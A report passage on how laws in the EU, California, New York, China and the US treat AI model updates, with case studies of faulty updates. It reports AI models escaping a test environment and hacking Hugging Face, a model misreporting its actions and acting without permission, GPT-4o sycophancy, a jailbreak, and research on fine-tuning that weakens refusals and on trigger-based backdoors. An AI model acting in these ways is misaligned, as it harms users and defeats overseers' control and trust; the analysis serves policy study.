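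Because of the benchmark test, this route also suits cheaper or safer versions of a model much better than improved ones. A quantised model might well qualify. DeepSeek's V3-0324, which improved greatly in mathematics, would have had trouble qualifying against the original V3 if it had also scored higher on tests of dangerous abilities as a result.

The AI Office cannot veto an update in advance, but the Act lets the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 the Commission can also impose fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

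Staffing limits how many more filings the office could handle. The experts who led the drafting assumed only five to fifteen companies would be covered, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. If ten companies each filed a material update every week, the unit would receive 520 reports a year, and each might concern several kinds of catastrophe.

### California and New York

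California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It can include all of this in the system card, the safety document that large developers usually publish at launch.

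SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they have no stated test.

Unlike insurers, which don't choose their own flex bands, developers write the definition themselves. This has some advantages. Developers know their models better than legislators do, they can revise the test as the technology changes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation if a large developer ignores its own framework. But a company that writes a narrow definition will seldom owe a report, and two companies could lawfully treat the same update differently.

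California's legislature had earlier set a numerical threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the computation for an original model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the Commission's third, and a smaller share for larger originals. Developers could have applied this test without much argument, but almost no weekly update would have met it.

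SB 53 most closely resembles a file-and-use regime with no waiting period, except that the company publishes its report instead of filing it for review, and no official can disapprove the update based on that report.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require a report much like California's for new and substantially modified models. Like California's law, it does not define "substantially modified". The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this ban.

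The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which reviews New York's insurance rates. The office can make rules, so it could presumably define a substantial modification without a new statute, whereas California's law leaves the definition to developers.

### China's registration of generative AI services

In China, a new public chatbot needs approval in practice, although the official term is "filing". The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must undergo a security assessment and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities. Public chatbots generally fall into this group.

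The filing procedure comes from older rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules are use-and-file, since a company files within ten working days of starting its service and reports any change to the filed details within ten working days of making it. But for generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices review the company's documents and test results before the public launch, and the company waits until they register the service, with no deemer period. A company whose product only calls an already registered model can usually go through a lighter local procedure.

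The rules for later changes are much less clear. The Interim Measures mention changes to a filing but set no threshold at which an updated model needs a new review. A technical standard published in 2024, which officials use in registration, recommends that the provider repeat its own security assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define the word. A cautious company presumably asks its provincial office, so outsiders have little idea which updates need a new review.

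Under the same standard, a model being tested should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a company from meeting the first by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. Much of what the model ought to refuse is political, so the standard is partly an instrument of censorship. Still, it gives companies a way to check changes in refusal behaviour, which neither the European nor the American rules do.

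### One refusal update under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Virologists complain that the model refuses ordinary laboratory questions. The company retrains it with 10²³ FLOP to refuse fewer of them, and replaces the old weights without changing the model's name. For China's rules, assume a registered chatbot runs on the model.

| Rule | Does it apply in December 2026? | What the update requires | Nearest type |
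|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to signatories | A full risk assessment before release if the change is material, then a report within 5 business days | Use-and-file |
| EU high-risk rules | No | A new conformity assessment of an affected high-risk system, if the change is a substantial modification | "No file", or prior approval by a notified body |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A public report by release, if the company's own test is met | File-and-use, without power to object |
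| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same report | File-and-use, without power to object |
| China's registration rules | Yes | The provider's own assessment if the update is "important"; notice within 10 working days if filed details change | Use-and-file |

In the EU, the retrained model is legally the same model, but the Code probably still requires a full assessment. The old refusals were presumably part of the company's case that its model would not help someone make a biological weapon, and loosening them weakens that case. The company could use the "similarly safe" route only if it showed that the looser refusals didn't materially increase the risk.

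If the retraining had made the model refuse more virology questions, the company's justification would normally still have held, and the Code would not have required an immediate update. The Code therefore treats loosening a model's safeguards differently from tightening them, as US drug law does with warnings on labels.

The Code's requirements also depend on the subject of the refusals. The looser medicine classifier described earlier let through questions about overdoses, which could kill individual users but would probably not create a systemic risk, so the Code might require nothing before release. If someone died and the model was involved, the company would have to report the death within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. The Model Report must list the topics the model should refuse, but GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*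 interprets this as covering refusals that could significantly affect systemic risk, so the list might not include overdoses.

New EU prohibitions on AI systems that generate certain sexual material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They cover systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The amending regulation names refusal training as one such safeguard. If an update weakened a model's refusals so much that its safeguards were no longer adequate, the provider could be offering a prohibited system even though it never had to file the change.

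An outside company that made the virology change would face a much lighter rule than the original developer. The change uses 10²³ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the one-third threshold for this model and 3% of the fallback threshold. The company would almost certainly not become the model's provider, even though the effect on refusals could be the same as if the developer had made the change.

A model update can also change other companies' products, such as medical devices built on a general-purpose model. Once the high-risk rules apply, a firm whose recruitment software requests the model by a general name will have to work out whether the developer's update has substantially modified its product. A change in which virology questions the model refuses would hardly matter for recruitment, but a change in how it treats questions about age or disability might.

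In California, a company's own framework determines whether it must publish a new report when an update weakens a model's safeguards against biological weapons. If the framework counts that change as a substantial modification, the company must publish the report, perhaps as a few pages added to its system card, by the day of release. If the framework counts only large gains in ability, the company can release the update without a report. New York will give companies much the same discretion in January unless the new office writes a definition.

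The Chinese chatbot's company would rerun the refusal tests if it considered the update important. Answering more harmless laboratory questions would help the model stay under the 5% limit on refusing harmless questions, but if it also began answering questions it should refuse, its refusal rate on those could fall below the required 95%. A model could also pass by refusing 96% of the questions it should refuse, yet have a serious fault. It could still answer every question about making viruses more dangerous, if those made up less than 4% of that test.

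## Should governments approve AI models before release?

No US law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. But in 2026 the federal government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to postpone a general release. Supporters and opponents of approval both cite these events. They disagree mostly about who should be able to stop a release and on what evidence, and few explain what should happen when a model changes after passing review.

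### A voluntary review

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave only a limited group of companies access to its model Mythos, because it considered the model too good at finding software security flaws to release more widely. The White House began to consider mandatory testing. Kevin Hassett, the director of its National Economic Council, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs. An early draft of the executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory tests, according to The Next Web.

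President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers may let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

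On paper this is weaker than file-and-use. Nobody has to file, and the order attaches no consequence to an objection.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for approved cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain from US companies, to bar every foreign national from both. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter ordering it gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

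The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the company is right, withdrawing Fable 5 left the ability that had alarmed officials available in other models.

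On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models.

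Anthropic's remedy was to update the system layer with a new safety classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The most forceful American intervention so far therefore ended with officials examining a change that a rule about model weights would not have covered.

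Approval before release would probably not have prevented the episode. Testers, including some from the US and British governments, had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, the officials who ordered the withdrawal had not taken part in those evaluations. Whatever a government does before release, it needs a way to respond to faults that appear afterwards, and the directive was a crude one.

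OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited the model to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

### The unpublished framework

In early August, officials showed technology companies the framework the June order called for, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it.

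The review concentrates on cybersecurity and on leading US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). It exempts open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. That may change, since officials told companies they were considering extending the review to these models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The exemption is hard to justify by risk alone, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did.

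On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the rules and their legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the rules (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found.

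Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's index of those records lists the framework as seven pages long. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages identifying the trusted partners to which an AI company may give early access to a covered model. Officials were thus clearing individual customers as well as models, and they began five weeks before the framework was finished.

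No public source explains how the framework treats updates. The order refers to "new AI models" and to models "under development", which suggests that its drafters had launches in mind. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to release as possible. Testing such a version reduces the chance that the developer changes the model between the test and the launch, but it does not address changes made after launch.

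Anthropic's promises are the closest thing to a published rule. The company has promised to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It has also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak so that officials can test them, but not to delay releasing them until testing is finished. Neither promise would cover a weekly package that loosened a classifier for questions about medicines.

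Retraining that made an older model much better at hacking would be a harder case. The model might then meet the threshold for coverage, but that threshold is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer might be unable to tell whether an update has crossed it.

### The case for approval

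Sexton argues that the most powerful models should face mandatory vetting, as cars, medicines and nuclear technology do, and that models that fail should stay off the market. Under a voluntary scheme, any developer can withdraw. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers this too small for systematic work and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million. Sexton also wants evaluation to continue after release and any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. This proposal comes closest of those discussed here to dealing with updates, but it doesn't specify which updates would need a new decision.

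Sexton concedes much of the case against prior approval in the memo. New models appear every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, and a president could misuse a power over releases. Sexton answers that the government already has an effective veto, so a statute with known criteria would be an improvement. This is persuasive on political misuse but less so on speed, because hiring more testers with a larger budget does not make regulators willing to decide before they feel certain.

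Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States already has licensing. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the case of OpenAI, which planned open access to GPT-5.6 until it received a government request, two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

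The administration can answer that its order disclaims licensing and that participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats participation as voluntary, and warns of gaps if major developers decline. For the few companies at the frontier, Conner's description seems more accurate, because no executive who watched Fable 5 disappear would lightly refuse a request. But an ordinary licensing system would give those companies written criteria, a date for the decision and a way to appeal in return. Conner accepts that the executive may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but asks Congress to pair that power with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

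### The case against approval

Castro wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* for the Center for Data Innovation while the White House was still considering its order. Castro expects technical decisions to become political once a company needs the government's permission to release a model. Castro's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over limits on military use, in which the government would have had far more leverage if it could have delayed every Anthropic release.

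Supporters of a statute fear the same abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. Supporters conclude that Congress should write rules for a power the executive has already used, whereas Castro would rather not create a permission system. Events in June exposed a weakness in Castro's position, because officials exercised approval power without a statute.

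Castro also objects to delay and notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Reviews of changes can be much faster. FDA decides most manufacturing supplements for drugs within four months, and the administration cleared GPT-5.6 in 12 days. Yet even four months would exceed the time that Google's Gemini 4 Argon spent in the Gemini app before its successor arrived. (For the cost of delay in numbers, see "When is it worth making an update wait?")

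Critics also argue that approval would burden American companies while foreign open-weight models stayed available online. Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 supports this argument for that particular exploit. Supporters reply that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, so holding back a new ability can give defenders time to repair their software before attackers can use that ability. This justifies a short wait when a model's hacking ability advances greatly, but does little to justify reviewing an update that only brings a model level with what anyone can download.

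In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on their own characteristics, such as their spending on AI research, rather than on whether one of their models crosses a threshold. A company would then have duties covering how it manages risk across everything it builds. This approach suits frequent updates fairly well, because a regulator could inspect the process that produces fifty packages a year without approving each one.

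But a company with a sound process can still release a bad package, and an outsider can't tell from its record whether this week's classifier misses questions about overdoses. A small company that modifies a powerful open-weight model might also spend too little to be covered. Drug and device law avoids a choice between the two approaches by requiring companies to assess every change themselves and seek permission for the riskier ones.

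Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that a review at release can't prevent harm a model does earlier, while only its developer is using it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, and Nolan reports that at least one of the models was unreleased. A requirement to seek approval before release would not have applied, since OpenAI was still testing.

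Supporters of review can reply that it could begin before launch. The August framework's reported limits on staff access are a step in that direction, but they apply only during the 30 days. Officials prefer to receive models that are nearly finished, so developers may already have used them internally for months. A longer wait for approval could make matters worse if the developer kept using the model in the meantime, because outsiders would have no chance to find its faults.

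### Is an AI model enough like a drug?

Castro rejects Hassett's comparison outright, arguing that a drug acts on the body while a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in more depth in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator sets minimum standards for experiments and grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. Such a system is attractive for AI because it requires companies to gather evidence about their products that they might otherwise never collect, and gives customers a reason to trust what reaches the market.

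They nonetheless conclude that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, first because the product is hard to define. A tablet's contents are fixed at the factory, but a model that passes review on Monday may have a new system prompt by Friday, and by the end of the month another company may have retrained it or connected it to tools. If the licence covers the product name, it covers versions that nobody has tested. If it covers a single snapshot with its prompt and classifiers, every correction needs a new licence. Drug law avoids this problem by sorting changes according to their potential for harm.

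Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the harms in question. A drug trial can measure how many patients recover or fall ill, but no trial can measure how often a model would help somebody cause a catastrophe that has never happened. A regulator would therefore have to judge from indirect evidence, such as whether the model can complete steps of an attack.

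Another difference is that most drugs mainly endanger the patients who take them, whereas a cyberattack carried out with an AI model can hurt people who have never used the model. This makes a procedure built around clinical trials less suitable for AI, but if anything it strengthens the case for public oversight, since the victims didn't choose to take the risk.

Responsibility is also divided among companies. One may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it to hospitals, so a licence for the first covers only part of what can go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest that governments first learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve testing methods, which could resolve some of these difficulties.

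### Who must act to stop a release?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials did nothing, or failed to persuade the judge, the release would go ahead.

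The bill would have made a large difference in the Fable 5 case. The Commerce Department acted alone and, by Anthropic's account, after offering only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Under the bill, the government would have had to prove its case to a judge. Anthropic would have answered that Kimi K2.7 could do the same, and the government would probably have lost. The bill therefore protects companies well against a mistaken or hostile official. The danger is that the government may be unable to prove an imminent catastrophe until after release, when attackers have had time to experiment.

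Anthropic had supported a broader power in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, had in mind an agency that could block or pull models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly.

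In November Amodei proposed a different scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It combines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies with a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait needs no decision by an official or a judge, so it doesn't depend on an overworked regulator acting in time. It also covers internal use, which the usual release review does not.

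Two other designs fall between these. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, licensed private evaluators would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public.

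Another proposal requires CAISI to evaluate models but gives it no power to block them, and lets the developer release a model if the evaluation misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, comments that such a rule is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to do the evaluations. Deemer periods in insurance have the same weakness, but an insurance regulator who finishes in time can refuse the filing.

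| Design | If officials do nothing | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| US practice in 2026 | The release is lawful, though leading companies have waited for clearance | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Leaked Anthropic bill | The release goes ahead | A court, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's November plan | A much stronger model may not help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days | The government, for risky training |
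| FRONTIER Act | The release goes ahead | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| CAISI evaluation with a deadline | The release goes ahead after the deadline | Nobody, under the proposal itself |

The designs focus on catastrophic risks, and none would clearly cover the faulty medicine classifier. The duties in state and EU law (see "What do AI laws require when a model changes?") and the prospect of lawsuits would still be the main checks on updates of that kind.

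### Prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block expression before it happens. The law ordinarily lets people speak and punishes any unlawful harm afterwards. Castro's comparison of models with publishing relies on this tradition. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled, and the answer may depend on what the developer releases. Publishing weights resembles publishing a document more than running a paid service does, so exempting open-weight models also lets the government avoid its most difficult constitutional case.

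The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that requiring an export licence for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding. People can read source code, and programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but it is harder to claim the same for a model's billions of numerical weights.

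The government can lawfully license some protected speech if the procedure is strict enough. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must bear the burden of proof and must either grant the licence or go to court within a short fixed time, and that a court must promptly make the final decision. The leaked Anthropic bill comes close to meeting these requirements. FDA's rule for major drug changes does not, because a company must keep waiting even if the agency misses its target times. A similar rule for AI would be much easier to challenge if a court treated the model as speech.

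Requiring approval for updates could raise sharper concerns about political censorship than requiring it for launches. An update can change the system prompt, the written text developers use to influence how a chatbot discusses politics and other subjects. An official who approves each new version could reject one because of the opinions it would produce, while citing safety as the reason.

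## Have small updates changed models in ways that mattered?

In 2025 and 2026, changes that looked small made one chatbot encourage users' harmful impulses, made another post antisemitic abuse, and made a coding assistant perform worse for weeks. The companies' tests didn't stop any of these changes before release. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other updates went out without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. They are still useful for designing a filing rule, because they show what a filing would have contained and whether a reviewer could have spotted the fault.

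### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them used it for personal advice.

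The fault came from the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

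A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a candid one on the main signal and 3 points higher on the new signals. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 1 point. If adding several new signals reduces that weight to 50%, the flattering answer wins by half a point. Each addition may be too small to change the winner by itself, so a regulator who reviewed a separate filing for each might have approved them all.

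The combined update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the checks before release tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers and released it.

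By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days. As with the o4-mini snapshot, a filing due after thirty days would have come too late to matter.

I doubt prior approval would have caught the fault. The regulator would have received favourable test results, perhaps with a note about some testers' unease, and would have had to think of asking for a sycophancy test that the developer hadn't run. Prior approval could also have delayed the Sunday night repair, which was itself an update, unless the rule exempted urgent fixes.

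OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and so had not announced it in advance. US drug law lets companies decide initially which tier a change belongs in, and under a similar rule OpenAI would probably have put this update in a light one. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and in September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for this kind of reason. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

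### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when people tag it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for these replies so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users saw these replies at once, and Grok stopped posting them within a few hours.

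This change got through because whoever made it avoided the tests. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed it and promised tighter checks on employees. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, according to Newsday.

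The July incident was worse. On 6 July xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) reports that the new instructions also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI separately updated code that prepares material before it reaches Grok. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments, called itself "MechaHitler" and published instructions for harming Will Stancil, a political commentator. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, 16 hours after the code update.

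xAI blamed the code. The update had accidentally added a set of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see whether the fault disappears. It traced the behaviour to three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok was to be unafraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. In a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it.

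That explanation may be incomplete. WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt on the night of 8 July, although xAI did not blame that line in its account. The two changes overlapped and pushed in a similar direction, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

xAI says that it normally tests a new model alone, then tests it again with Grok's prompt and tools attached, using simulated X users of many kinds. It did not say whether the code update went through those tests. After the incident it simulated the threads that had produced the worst posts, which suggests that the earlier tests had not covered them well.

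On the morning of 8 July, Grok was following a longer set of instructions than the one published on GitHub after the May incident, so publishing the prompt had not solved the problem of hidden instructions. A regulator who had approved the published file would not have approved the full instructions Grok was using.

Deliberate edits to the prompt, which required no new weights, also shifted the political slant of Grok's answers. According to The Decoder, The New York Times tested successive versions and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had pushed answers to the right on more than half of the test questions. Answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

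### Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar series of problems with Claude Code, its programming assistant. The consequences were much less serious than Grok's, but the problems are better documented, because Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for each of three changes.

| Change | In use in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Shorter waits, but users found Claude less intelligent |
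| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things |
| A prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Worse coding, including a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic misjudged the first change. Its tests had shown slightly lower performance, which the company accepted in return for speed and disclosed to users. The second change contained a bug that went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the product. The bug affected only sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

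Anthropic had tested the third change for weeks without seeing any decline. It found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The drop came from an instruction that sounds like a matter of style, a 25-word limit on text between tool uses.

Users reported all this as one vague decline. Because the changes reached different groups at different times, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. This is a practical argument for even the lightest filing duty, since a dated list of changes would let customers or a regulator check what the company had changed around the time the complaints began.

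A system can also get worse when nobody intended to change the model. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025, according to a company account that Willison (2025) quotes. No filing rule could have covered these bugs, or OpenAI's accidental cut to thinking time, in advance.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The history of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality suggests caution about accepting even a reasonable argument that an update is safe because it concerns one small feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

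OpenAI found that ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, a reward signal meant to encourage a nerdy style had favoured answers containing creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The company had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

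Answers written by one model then entered the training data of later ones. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did because OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. The habit was harmless, but a filing could have accurately described the change as a reward for one optional personality, and a reviewer would have had no hint of what followed.

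Researchers have deliberately produced more serious side effects. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained models further and then tested them with 330 harmful requests, using GPT-4 to grade the answers. After training on ten examples of harmful compliance, at a cost of less than $0.20, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with almost nine in ten of the requests.

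Training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, which matters more for ordinary updates than the effect of training on harmful data. "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 32% after training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. For Meta's Llama 2, the rate rose from under 1% to 16%. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

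Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and recommendations to enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

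Training on secure code did not have this effect, so programming examples alone did not cause it. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a good reason, such as a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter. A plausible explanation is that the easiest way for training to produce covert sabotage is to make the model act like a malicious character in general.

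In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a marker appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to about half of the eight questions when they included the marker, and to almost none when they didn't. A reviewer who didn't know the marker would probably have passed this model.

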